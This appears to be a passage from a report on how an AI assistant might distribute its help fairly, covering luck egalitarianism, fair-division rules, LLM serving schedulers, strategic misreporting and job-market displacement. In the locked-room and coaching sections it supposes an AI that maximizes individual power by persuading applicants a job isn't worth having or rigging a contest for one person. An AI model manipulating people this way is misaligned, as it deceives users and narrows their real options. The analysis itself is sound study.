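Anderson (1999), who coined the name "luck egalitarianism", argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* that the theory abandons people who made bad choices because it considers their losses their own fault. Suppose Eric has two options left, and neither is seeing a doctor. An assistant that strictly applied Dworkin's distinction would conclude that he has no claim of justice to help with finding a free clinic. Luck egalitarians can avoid such results by requiring everyone to buy insurance, but Anderson regards this as paternalistic.

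Anderson's alternative, democratic equality, guarantees all law-abiding citizens access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times. Beyond this limited range of goods, people are responsible for themselves. An AI could similarly keep a short list of options, such as medical care and legal advice, that it would help anyone regain, regardless of what they had done. Somebody would have to write the list, but it could be much shorter than a full list of valuable options.

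Luck egalitarians have a reasonable reply to the charge of harshness. Cohen says only that people should be as equal as other values allow, so compassion could still be a reason to help Eric even if equality isn't. Arneson's reply to Anderson, *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), describes the ideal as removing inequalities that arise through no fault or choice of the people who suffer them. In the 1995 postscript, Arneson had already suggested giving extra weight both to people who are badly off and to people who are more deserving. If the AI counted each option for Eric as three-quarters of an option for Ana, it would help Ana when their gains were equal, but it would help Eric if he could gain two options and Ana only one.

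Weights like these don't resolve Anderson's other objections. One is that the theory expresses contempt by helping people on the grounds that they are inferior. Another is that it requires intrusive judgements about how responsibly people have behaved. In 1998, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff described how humiliating this can be. To get benefits when there is plenty of work, unemployed people may have to prove to an official that they have tried to find a job and that nobody wants them, which they may not have wanted to admit even to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* discusses such "humiliating revelations" alongside the wider complaint that theories of luck neglect equal status.

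An assistant could infer someone's circumstances from ordinary conversations instead of an interview. But people may find it just as humiliating to learn that an AI has secretly classified them as unable to find work, and they would have had no chance to correct its judgement. Cohen jokes about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who visits people to ask if they are unusually happy. An assistant that people consult about their health, money and relationships would already have much of the information this official wants.

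Roemer and Trannoy's better solution is to base help on people's problems instead of their histories. In their example, a quarter of the population is poor, and only the poor risk tuberculosis, while both rich and poor can get cancer. A health ministry has $3,000 per person to spend and must treat everyone with the same disease alike. To maximize average life expectancy, it would spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. Roemer's rule would change these amounts to $686 for cancer and $13,027 for tuberculosis. The life expectancies of rich and poor people at the same effort rank would then differ by less than a year.

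The ministry needs survey data to calculate these amounts, but the hospital needs only a diagnosis, so no patient has to say how poor they are or how much they exercise. Similarly, an assistant could spend more time on appeals against refused benefits than on holiday plans, because people who need such appeals have usually had worse circumstances. Eric would then get the same help as Ana if he had the same problem, and neither would have to explain how they got into it.

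This approach is less precise than judging each case. Roemer and Trannoy acknowledge that the ministry could narrow the gap further if it treated rich and poor patients differently. The assistant would also miss people whose problems are unusual for their circumstances. Even so, these drawbacks seem worth accepting so that the assistant doesn't have to judge every user's character.

### Fresh starts

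Fleurbaey has also defended a more forgiving policy, which gives a fresh start to people who regret how they used their share. The usual objection is that this is unfair to careful people, who have to pay for it. He replies that the freedom to change one's mind is important and worth some cost to others.

Suppose Finn and Gia each get ten hours of an assistant's time, to use over two years. Finn uses nine hours in the first year, while Gia uses five. At the start of the second year, Finn wants to train for a new career and wishes he had saved more hours. An unforgiving policy would leave him with one hour and Gia with five. A fresh-start policy would pool the remaining six hours and give them three each.

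If people expect a fresh start, they have less reason to save. If Finn and Gia both used nine hours in the first year, they would have only one each in the second. Some people might also claim to regret choices that they would happily make again. Fleurbaey proposes combining forgiveness with limits on early choices. If nobody could use more than seven hours in the first year, Finn would have three left and Gia would still have five. A fresh start would then give them four each, so Gia would lose one hour instead of two.

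A fresh start is much easier to justify when the help can be copied. If Eric wants to know how to deal with his debts, explaining it to him takes almost nothing away from Ana, so there is little reason to ask whether he deserves it. The dispute about responsibility matters most for rival options and for the assistant's limited time.

### What an assistant could know about effort

Arneson wrote that the agencies responsible for distributing goods would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts needed to measure people's opportunities. An AI assistant could know more. Suppose Ana tells it that she sends four job applications a month, and Ben tells it that he sends six. People in Ana's circumstances usually send two, and people in Ben's usually send ten. Roemer's standard compares each person's effort with that of people in similar circumstances, so by that standard Ana is trying harder.

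That conclusion depends on the assistant knowing all the relevant circumstances. Roemer's method attributes to effort whatever the recorded circumstances don't explain. If Ana has an undiagnosed illness, the method counts its effects as a lack of effort. Roemer and Trannoy point out that measured inequality of opportunity is therefore a lower bound on the true amount. An assistant would make this error about people who say little about themselves, perhaps because they value their privacy or find their difficulties hard to describe.

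Collecting more data about people can also move an AI that uses Roemer's rule from one principle to almost the opposite. If the AI puts everyone in a single type, all differences count as effort, and the rule maximizes the average number of options. If it knows so much that each person is their own type, no differences count as effort, and the rule gives absolute priority to the person with the fewest options. Roemer and Trannoy think each society should decide which circumstances count. Designers who follow this advice would need to fix the list of circumstances beforehand instead of letting the AI extend it whenever it finds another pattern.

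Machine learning researchers have met the same problem in decisions about loans and jobs. In 2019, Hoda Heidari and colleagues showed that several common tests of fairness for predictive models are special cases of equality of opportunity, each with its own assumption about what people are responsible for. For example, one test requires people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of getting it, whatever group they belong to. This treats the ability to repay as each person's responsibility, although it may depend heavily on their parents' wealth.

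If the amount of help depends on effort or circumstances, people also have a reason to misreport them. Someone might exaggerate an illness or ask the assistant to draft job applications they never intend to send. Basing help on the kind of problem removes the reward for both, though people could still describe a holiday plan as something more urgent.

Designers can check whether an assistant makes opportunities more equal without judging individual users. Andreoli and Lefranc (2013), in *Equalization of Opportunity*, treat luck as a third influence alongside circumstances and effort, and compare the gap between people with different circumstances before and after a policy. Suppose people with a poor start have 2, 4 or 6 options, from bad luck to good, while equally hard-working people with a good start have 5, 7 or 8. With the assistant, the first group has 5, 6 or 8 and the second has 7,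 8 or 9. The gap narrows from 3, 3 and 2 options to 2, 2 and 1.

Because the gap is smaller at every level of luck, people should agree that the advantage has shrunk, whatever they think about risk. If the assistant had instead changed the gaps to 1, 2 and 4, cautious people might call this an improvement because the unlucky would be closer together, but people who care more about the best possible result might disagree.

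## Dividing an assistant's limited help

An assistant can give only limited help, even when it knows who has the strongest claim to it. Its attention and computing time run out, a meeting room it books for one team is closed to the others, and some systems let only one person edit at a time. Mathematicians and economists have studied how to divide such things since the 1940s, in a field called fair division. They mostly set aside how well off people are at the start and ask whether each person gets a fair share by their own valuation.

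### Tests of a fair division

Suppose an assistant can give away three things this week, and Ana and Ben each divide ten points among them to show how much they value each.

| | Computing run | Monday room | Tuesday room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A division among n people is proportional if everyone gets at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole collection, which here is five points. As with option sets, it is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's bundle. When the assistant gives everything away, an envy-free division is also proportional, because someone who values their own bundle at least as much as every other must value it at no less than the average, which is 1/n of the total.

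No division of these three things passes either test, since whoever doesn't get the computing run gets at most four points. Researchers therefore often use a weaker test, envy-freeness up to one item, which lets Ana envy Ben as long as removing one item from his bundle would end her envy. A division passes if Ben gets the run and Ana gets both rooms. It also passes if Ben gets the run and the Tuesday room, although Ana then has only three points. It fails if Ben gets the run and the Monday room, because even without the run, Ana would prefer his room to hers.

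The other standard test is efficiency, also called Pareto optimality. A division is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. For example, leaving the Tuesday room empty is inefficient.

If people take turns choosing, the result is always envy-free up to one item. The person who chooses second may envy the other's first choice, but after that, the second person always chooses before the other does. Taking turns can be inefficient, though, as Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) point out in *Fair Public Decision Making*.

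### Multiplying people's gains

The maximum Nash welfare rule picks the division with the largest product of everyone's gains. Here it gives Ben the computing run and Ana both rooms, for a product of 7 × 4 = 28. If every division leaves somebody with nothing, the rule first gives something to as many people as it can and then maximizes the product of their gains.

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, by Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, proves that when a bundle is worth the sum of its items, this rule always produces a division that is efficient and envy-free up to one item. Efficiency is easier to prove, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the product that the rule maximizes.

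The argument about envy takes a few more steps. Let a be Ana's value for her own bundle and e her value for Ben's. Among Ben's items, find the one that would give Ana the most value for each point it costs Ben, and let g be its value to her. This item is the best bargain in his bundle, so losing it costs Ben at most a fraction g/e of his total. Moving it to Ana would therefore multiply the product by at least

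(1 + g/a) × (1 − g/e)

This is more than 1 whenever e − g is greater than a, that is, whenever Ana would still envy Ben's bundle without that item. But the product was already as large as possible, so she can't envy him by more than one item.

*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) considers rules that maximize the sum of some function of each person's gain. It shows that only the logarithm, which is equivalent to maximizing the product of the gains, always limits envy to one item. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that no other function always limits envy to any fixed number of items. An assistant that divided items with Heitzig and Potham's P could therefore leave one person envying another by more than a hundred items.

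### Six hours for Ana and Ben

Now suppose the assistant has six hours to divide. Each hour adds four options for Ana and one for Ben.

| Rule | Hours for Ana, Ben | Options gained by Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 6, 0 | 24, 0 |
| Nash welfare | 3, 3 | 12, 3 |
| P's penalties (ξ = 1), applied to gains | 2, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Equal gains | 1.2, 4.8 | 4.8, 4.8 |

If Ana gets x hours, the product of the gains is 4x × (6 − x), which is largest when x is 3. The 4 scales the product equally for every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best. The split that maximizes Nash welfare therefore doesn't depend on the units in which each person's gains are measured. If the designers described each of Ana's new options in ten variants, her measured gain would rise to 40 an hour, but she would still get three hours. The same change would reduce her time from two hours to about 49 minutes under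 P's penalties, and from 72 minutes to about 9 under equal gains.

This helps when the AI's model of the world has more detail about some people than others. It also means Ana can't get more time by exaggerating all her gains tenfold.

Nash welfare divides the assistant's time without regard to how fast each person gains options, which is a fault when the differences in speed are real. Ben may gain options slowly because a disability makes each task take him longer. Nash welfare would give him three hours of help whether he gained one option an hour or a tenth of one. That seems fair if the assistant owes people equal amounts of its time, but much less so if it owes them results.

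The best division depends on whether the assistant multiplies only the gains from the six hours, as above, or each person's total options. If Ana already has 2 options and Ben has 8, multiplying their totals favors giving Ana all six hours, for a product of 26 × 8 = 208. Splitting the time equally would give 14 × 11 = 154. Two designers could therefore both say they were maximizing Nash welfare and still divide the same six hours very differently.

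### Equal budgets

Another approach, competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, divides things through an imaginary market. The economist Hal Varian developed it in the 1970s. It works as follows:

1. Give everyone the same number of tokens, which are worthless outside the market.
2. Set a price for each thing.
3. Let each person choose the bundle they like best among those they can afford.
4. Raise the price of anything people want too much of, lower the price of anything left over, and repeat until demand matches supply.

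Suppose the assistant also has six computing credits to give away, each worth one option to Ana and half an option to Ben. Ana and Ben get six tokens each. If an hour and a credit each cost one token, both people spend all their tokens on hours and ask for twelve hours in total. Demand matches supply when an hour costs 4/3 of a token and a credit costs 2/3. Ana then buys 4.5 hours, and Ben buys 1.5 hours and all six credits.

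Ana gains 18 options and Ben gains 4.5. If they had split everything in half, Ana would have gained 15 and Ben still 4.5. No one in this kind of market envies anyone else's bundle, because they could have bought it instead. Conitzer and colleagues note that for things people can divide as finely as they like, the result is also the same as under maximum Nash welfare.

Items that can't be divided are harder to price. If Ana and Ben have equal budgets and both want the only room, no price lets just one of them afford it. Eric Budish's approximate version, designed for assigning university courses, makes the budgets slightly unequal to deal with this. According to Wikipedia's *Efficient approximately fair item allocation*, it limits envy to one item but may leave some items unused.

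### When one action helps several people

When an assistant unlocks a door for Ana, Ben may be able to use it too, whereas a slice of cake that Ana eats is gone for Ben. Conitzer and colleagues extended fair division to cases where one choice can benefit several people, which they call public decisions. The AI must choose one alternative on each of several issues, and each alternative may benefit any number of people.

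Suppose the assistant can unlock one door on each of two floors. On the first floor, one door adds three options for Ana alone, and another adds two each for Ana and Ben. The second floor offers the same choice, except that the three-option door helps only Ben. If Ana and Ben take turns choosing, each picks their own door and gains three options. If the assistant opens the shared door on both floors, each gains four. Nash welfare, the product of their gains, is therefore higher with the shared doors (16) than with turn-taking (9).

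Envy isn't a useful test here, because Ana would have the same options if she changed places with Ben. Proportionality still makes sense. Among n people, each person's fair share is 1/n of what they would gain if the AI decided every issue to suit them, so Ana's share is half of five, or 2.5.

Proportional outcomes aren't always possible, so Conitzer and colleagues relax this test too. The relaxed test requires only that each person would reach their share if the AI changed its decision on one issue in their favour. Maximum Nash welfare always passes this test and is always efficient. But the test is weak when there are few issues. If Ana and Ben want opposite things on two equally important issues, Ana could win both and the outcome would still pass, because winning either one would give Ben his share.

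A stricter standard guarantees each person what they could secure by choosing last when people take turns deciding issues. With n people, Nash welfare guarantees only 1/n of that amount, so someone in a building with ten residents might get a tenth of it. Leximin can guarantee the full amount if the AI first rescales everyone's gains so that these amounts are equal. This is a good reason to consider leximin for an assistant that mostly makes decisions affecting a whole building.

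Decisions may also constrain one another, as when fire rules forbid locking both exits. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies what fairness can require when such constraints rule out the usual proportional outcomes.

### Requests that arrive over time

An assistant rarely sees a whole week's requests at once. If a room becomes free on Monday, the assistant may have to assign it before knowing what will be available on Tuesday. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) proves that if items arrive one at a time and decisions are final, no method can guarantee envy-freeness up to one item, or even any fixed fraction of it.

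Decisions that each look reasonable when the assistant makes them can still leave someone envious whichever way the next item goes. For example, Ana and Ben both value the first item at 10, and the assistant gives it to Ana. The second is worth 100 to Ana and 1 to Ben. It has to go to Ben, who would otherwise have nothing while Ana had two items. The third is worth 100 to Ana and 10 to Ben. If Ben gets it, Ana has 10 points and would still envy him by 90 after we removed one of his items. If Ana gets it, Ben has 1 point and would still envy her by 9 after we removed one of hers.

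These proofs assume the worst possible sequence of items. *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances* (2025) describes earlier work in which a very simple method keeps envy growing more slowly than the number of items. If envy grew with the square root of that number, for instance, it would average a tenth of a point per item after 100 items and a hundredth after 10,000. This helps a resident who uses the assistant every day much more than someone who needs it only twice.

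*Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances* also notes that splitting even a few of the items avoids most of the strong impossibility results. An assistant can therefore allocate its time more fairly than it can allocate rooms, because time can be split. It can also learn from its mistakes when the same things become available again. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a method that proposes a division for the coming week, collects people's feedback and adjusts the next one. *Single-or-Sample* (2026) considers the reverse problem, in which the AI knows what it can give but not who will come.

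### How shared servers divide computing time

Companies that run language models already divide limited computing capacity among their customers. Many servers handle requests in the order they arrive, so one customer who sends thousands can delay everybody else. A limit on requests per minute prevents this but wastes capacity when the server is quiet. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter that avoids both problems.

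The scheduler keeps a count of the tokens, or pieces of text, that it has processed for each customer. Tokens the model writes usually count for more than tokens it reads, because they take more computation. When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting customer with the lowest count. It updates the counts as the model writes, so it doesn't have to predict how long an answer will be.

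A customer who returns after a quiet period would have a very low count and could take over the server. The scheduler therefore raises their count to at least the lowest count among the customers waiting. If Ben returns with a count of 200 and the lowest count among those waiting is 5,000, he starts again at 5,000, so he can't save up unused time. This suits a busy server, but it would be hard on a careful person like Gia, who used only five of her ten hours in the first year.

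Sheng and colleagues prove that while two customers both have requests waiting, the difference between the amounts of service they receive stays within a fixed limit, however long this continues. Under the usual token weights, this limit is at most twice the best that any scheduler of this kind could guarantee. The scheduler can also give some customers a larger share by weighting their counts.

Customers who receive the same number of tokens may still receive unequal service. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single count can represent both what customers experience and the computing resources used, so it keeps a separate counter for each. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) instead limits how much later each token may arrive than it would if the customer had the server to themselves.

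AI agents complicate this further, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and small delays in each add up. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the time a task takes on a shared server with the time it would take alone, then adjusts for how busy the server is. If three tasks share one machine, a task that would take 10 minutes alone should take about 30. If it takes 60, its adjusted slowdown is 2.

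The Duru system gives priority to agents that have fallen behind their fair share. It reduced adjusted slowdown at the 99th percentile, near the worst end, by 44.4% on average. Its throughput was 91.8% to 127.4% that of the leading existing systems, so fairness improved with little or no loss of throughput.

These systems all divide machine time without measuring what people gain from it. In the six-hour example, a fair server would give Ana and Ben three hours each, the same split as under Nash welfare, but it would not check whether Ben's three hours helped him.

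### What people gain by misleading a shared helper

Most of these rules depend on what people report about their own gains. Under Nash welfare, a person can benefit by exaggerating some gains more than others, though not by exaggerating them all equally. In the example with computing credits, an hour was worth two credits to Ben. If he claims it is worth three, the price of an hour rises and Ana can buy only four. Ben gets the extra half hour and gains 5 options instead of 4.5, while Ana's gain falls from 18 to 16.

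Preventing such lies may require limiting what people can say about their preferences. According to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, no rule can be truthful, fair and efficient when people may place any value they like on each item. They show that a version of maximum Nash welfare achieves all three if each person either wants an item or doesn't. Even groups can't gain by lying together. But then Ben can't say that he wants an hour more than a credit, which the assistant may need to know.

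Charging people for the losses they impose on others can also encourage honesty. But people with more money could then buy more help, which is a drawback for an assistant that is supposed to expand options.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines the problem for a robot that learns by watching people. In an ordinary assistance game, the robot serves one person, who wants it to learn their true goals. When the robot serves several people and tries to maximize their total reward, each of them may do better by misleading it. The paper uses a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this incentive is almost unavoidable when people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards. If the robot's method involves no chance, it can keep people from gaining by misleading it only by limiting itself to two outcomes or letting one person decide.

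In a calculation with two simulated people in a small grid, one person's best demonstration depended on their partner's tastes. With one partner, the person did best by walking the route they really preferred. With another partner, who had different tastes, a misleading route worked better. The general strategy is to exaggerate how much you like or dislike something so that the robot's compromise moves in your direction.

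A follow-up with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), found that people have less reason to lie when their demonstrations have real consequences for them. Suppose three people vote among three plans, the most popular plan wins, and ties are broken at random. You value the plans at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people have voted for your second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so you do better by lying.

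Suppose you vote by carrying out a plan yourself and get its value as well. Voting honestly is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Under ordinary voting, a third of all possible sets of values give someone a reason to lie in some situation. When people vote by carrying out plans, that share falls to a ninth.

This favours assistants that learn from the work people already do over assistants that ask them what they need. But the consequences may have to be very large before people act honestly. In the researchers' grid, the strategic person became honest only when their own results mattered to them about a hundred times as much as the robot's. The people in these studies were simulated, and real users may be more honest or worse at lying.

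Honest behaviour can also fail to reveal a good compromise. Suppose Ana values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates only their favourite, so the robot never sees the middle action, although Ana's and Ben's values for it have the highest sum and the highest product. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding each person only for actions they haven't shown before, so that they gradually reveal their whole ranking.

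### How language models divide things

An assistant built on a language model may divide its help without using any of these formulas. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten problems from a 2007 study of how people divide goods, and asked each model for the fairest answer 100 times per problem. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only division that gave everyone equal value. GPT-4o chose it once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. In another problem, which included a small sum of money that could be used to even things out, 55.1% of people chose the equal outcome. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

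The models were not clearly less fair than the people. In nine of the ten problems, the most equal division was inefficient, so someone could have had more without anyone else getting less. A model that rejects such a division may only be avoiding leveling down, which means giving some people less when nobody else gets more.

The models' reasons were less defensible. They tended to hand out items one by one to whoever valued them highly, and they often compared values incorrectly. Their answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the people, which is a failure of anonymity. When given a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem tested. It therefore seemed to have different values depending on whether it had to construct a division or choose one from a menu.

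In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models assigned work to smaller models of varying ability. Many of the assigning models favoured total output over equality, and a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it allocated the work.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients instead of dividers. Each model played a pirate with a share of some treasure and answered the same questions as 150 people. Among shares that met one of three common fairness standards, people found 80% acceptable when they saw only their own share and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra found 33% and 19% acceptable. All the models accepted more than 80% of the available swaps that benefited both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. Some people gave up value to help someone else, but most models never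 did.

Han and colleagues warn that strict negotiators aren't necessarily safe. If Ana's assistant rejects every share that leaves her with any envy, it may turn down a room booking she would have been happy with. They also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard a model applied depended largely on how the question was worded. The models usually checked whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked if they wanted to swap.

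For now, it seems better to use the language model to find out what people value and leave the division to a fixed formula. The formula would produce the same result however someone worded the request, and people could inspect it. But they could also work out from it, as Ben did with his credits, which lie would get them more.

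## Options that only some people can have

Suppose ten people ask the same assistant to help them apply for the same job. The assistant could divide its time equally among them, but only one of them can get the job. If the help works equally well for all ten, each will have the same chance as before.

### Positional, rival and congested options

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, for at least some years without lowering its quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. People usually get these goods by ranking high in something else, such as income or qualifications.

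Philosophers mostly follow a later definition, from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift in 2006. On their definition, a good is positional if its absolute value to the person who has it depends on their place in the distribution of the good. So Hirsch would call the job positional, while Brighouse and Swift would apply the term to the qualification that helps someone get it. In this report, a positional option is one that fits Brighouse and Swift's definition, and the job is a rival option. The qualification is positional only because the jobs are scarce, which is why Tyssedal considers Hirsch's idea more basic.

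If someone else drives on Ana's road, she can still drive there, but the traffic slows them both. Hirsch counted this kind of congestion as positional too, but it depends on how many people use the road, not on how they rank. Building another road relieves congestion, while awarding more certificates makes each one less useful for getting a job.

*Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) distinguishes options that are positional only because of how people behave from those that are positional by definition. For example, if employers stopped preferring applicants with more education than a job needs, the extra education would no longer help anyone get ahead. Coming first in a race is positional by definition, because no change in people's behaviour could let everyone do it.

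Many options are only partly positional. A nursing course teaches people to nurse and also helps them get ahead of other applicants. An AI whose list of possible goals includes having a nursing certificate will count ten new options after helping ten people earn one, even if there is still only one nursing job.

### The locked room

G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who argued for equal access to advantage, also imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that each of them can reach. Anyone can unlock the door and leave, but it opens just long enough for one person, and nobody left inside can open it again. Each person is free to go because nobody else tries to leave, but Cohen called them collectively unfree because at most one of them could ever get out.

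Measures that score people one at a time give the locked room the same score as an ordinary room, which all ten people could leave one after another. In both rooms, each person can be certain of staying or of leaving, so each has 1 bit and the sum is 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's P is also the same for both rooms. The scores differ only when we count what the ten people could do together. In the ordinary room, each can stay or go whatever the others do, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. The locked room has 11 combinations, or about 3.5 bits, because either everyone stays or one of the ten leaves.

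Each prisoner's score is high only because the AI predicts that nobody else will go for the door. If it expected all ten to try, each would have about a one-in-ten chance. This gives an AI that maximizes individual power a reason to discourage people. Suppose it persuaded all ten job applicants that the job wasn't worth having. Any one of them could then get it by applying, so all ten scores would rise as if there were ten jobs.

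One fix is to count an option only if everyone who has it could use it at the same time. The philosopher John Gray pointed out that this rule excludes too many options. A telephone network can't carry every subscriber's call at once, but we don't usually think this makes the subscribers unfree.

Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, argues that the important difference is power. Any prisoner could trap the other nine by walking out, while one telephone user can barely affect another's calls. On the republican view of freedom, which Schmidt takes mainly from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is less free when subject to someone's unchecked power, even if nobody uses it. This explains what is wrong with the locked room without treating the group as having a freedom of its own.

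Another explanation, from Matthew Kramer, is that leaving without trapping anyone is a more valuable option than leaving by trapping nine people. Schmidt replies with a variation in which an innocent person shares the room with nine convicted criminals. If she leaves, they serve only the sentences they deserve, but if one of them leaves, she stays for life. She must wait two hours before she may go. Her leaving would wrong nobody, so Kramer's explanation doesn't apply, yet during those two hours the other nine can decide whether she stays in the room for life.

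Competing for a job falls somewhere between the telephone and the locked room. When one applicant is hired, the others lose that option, but they can usually apply elsewhere. Before an AI counts an option for several people, it should therefore check how many of them could use it together and what options the others would have left if one person used it.

### Is the total fixed?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner held that the total amount of liberty is constant, so one person can gain liberty only if others lose as much. A review of Steiner's *An Essay on Rights*, in *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, quotes a premise from the book's opening pages: "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom." People need space and physical things to act. While Ana has a meeting room, nobody else can use it, and when she leaves, someone else can gain only the control she gives up.

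It seems obvious that abolishing slavery increased total freedom. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that it would be obvious if abolition had left everyone else's freedom unchanged. But slaveholders lost control over other people, and if Steiner is right, their loss exactly cancelled the gain. Steiner could still object to how unequally slavery distributed freedom, but it is hard to believe that the total stayed the same.

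Part of the explanation is that, for Steiner, only other people can make someone unfree. If a rockfall blocks the only door to a room, the ten people inside can't leave, but nobody has taken any liberty from them. They have still lost the option of leaving, and nobody else has gained an option. A ramp at a library door can add options for one person without removing anyone else's. The total number of options can therefore change, although the number of places in a particular contest is often fixed.

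### Coaching one applicant out of ten

Suppose ten equally good applicants want one job, and the employer's choice works like a draw in which each has one ticket. Everyone has a 10% chance. If the AI's coaching has the effect of giving Ana two extra tickets, she holds three of 12 and her chance rises to 25%. The chance of each of the other nine falls to 8.3%. Her gain of 15 percentage points equals their combined loss.

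| Applicants coached | Chance for each coached applicant | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 5% |
| 9 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

Each applicant does better by accepting coaching, however many others have it. The first accepts it to get ahead, and the last accepts it because refusing would mean a 3.6% chance of success instead of 10%. If the coaching takes two hours each, the ten applicants spend 20 hours in total and each still has a 10% chance. Hirsch compared this kind of waste to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

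Hirsch and many later writers call such contests zero-sum. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, objects that gains and losses in value rarely cancel exactly. In the draw, any chance Ana gains is lost by others, but she may want the job far more than the person who would otherwise have got it. Drissen prefers the term "win-lose", which requires only that one person's gain comes at another's expense.

An AI that tries to increase individual power can have a reason to rig the contest. Suppose every applicant is also certain of being able to keep their present job, so each has two possible goals. With ζ = 2, the reliability exponent that Heitzig and Potham favour, an applicant with a 10% chance of the new job has a power of log₂(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.014 bits. Coaching Ana raises her power to 0.087 bits and lowers everyone else's to 0.010. The sum rises from 0.144 bits to 0.177, and P with ξ = 1 rises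 slightly too. Both are highest if the AI makes one applicant certain to win.

This happens because the exponent makes one reliable outcome count for more than several unreliable ones. That weighting is reasonable when all the outcomes belong to the same person, but it is a poor reason to replace ten people's chances with a certainty for one of them.

Coaching everyone can be useful. If the assistant teaches all ten applicants to be better nurses, the hospital's patients benefit whoever gets the job, and the other nine can use their skills elsewhere. Coaching may also help the employer see who would do the job best. If the hospital has two jobs but only one applicant who meets its standard, coaching another applicant up to that standard fills the second job without taking it from anyone. The assistant can ask whether its help would still be useful if everybody had it. Practice in nursing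 would be, but a trick for making an interviewer like you probably wouldn't.

### When job seekers get help

An ordinary trial can't show whether help created new opportunities or took them from other people. If researchers coached five of the ten applicants for one job, each coached applicant might have a 15% chance of getting it, compared with 5% for each of the others. But the employer would hire one person with or without the coaching. To detect displacement, researchers also need a comparison group in places where nobody gets the help.

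In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues report an experiment with young, educated job seekers in France. For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of these job seekers would be offered job-placement assistance: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose who in each area got the offer.

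After eight months, job seekers who were offered assistance were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly from displacing job seekers who weren't offered assistance, particularly in weak labour markets. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. In an area with plenty of unfilled jobs, the same assistance might have displaced far fewer people.

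Online advice can have the same problem. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann et al., 2022) describes a large trial in Denmark in which an online dashboard showed unemployed people vacancies and recommended occupations. In regions where fewer than half of job seekers had access to the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more people had it, recipients competed with one another because the advice had led them to apply for similar jobs.

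This result is especially relevant to an assistant with millions of users. Its designers might test career advice on a few thousand people, find that it works well and release it to everyone. Much of the benefit could then disappear, even though each conversation would look as helpful as it had in the test.

### Applications written with AI

Research on AI-assisted job applications has found that the assistance helps applicants but can also make applications a weaker signal of ability. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton studied nearly half a million people on an online labour platform. A randomly chosen group received software help with the writing in their profiles and was 8% more likely to be hired. The researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with them afterwards. They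 suggest that clear writing makes it easier for employers to judge a person's ability, which would be a benefit even if everyone had the software. But some of the additional hires could still have been for jobs that people without the software would otherwise have got.

Software that writes a whole job application may hide how able the applicant is. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job. Tailoring an application took effort, so it was a sign of ability. After language models arrived, employers no longer paid more for tailored applications. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest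 fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

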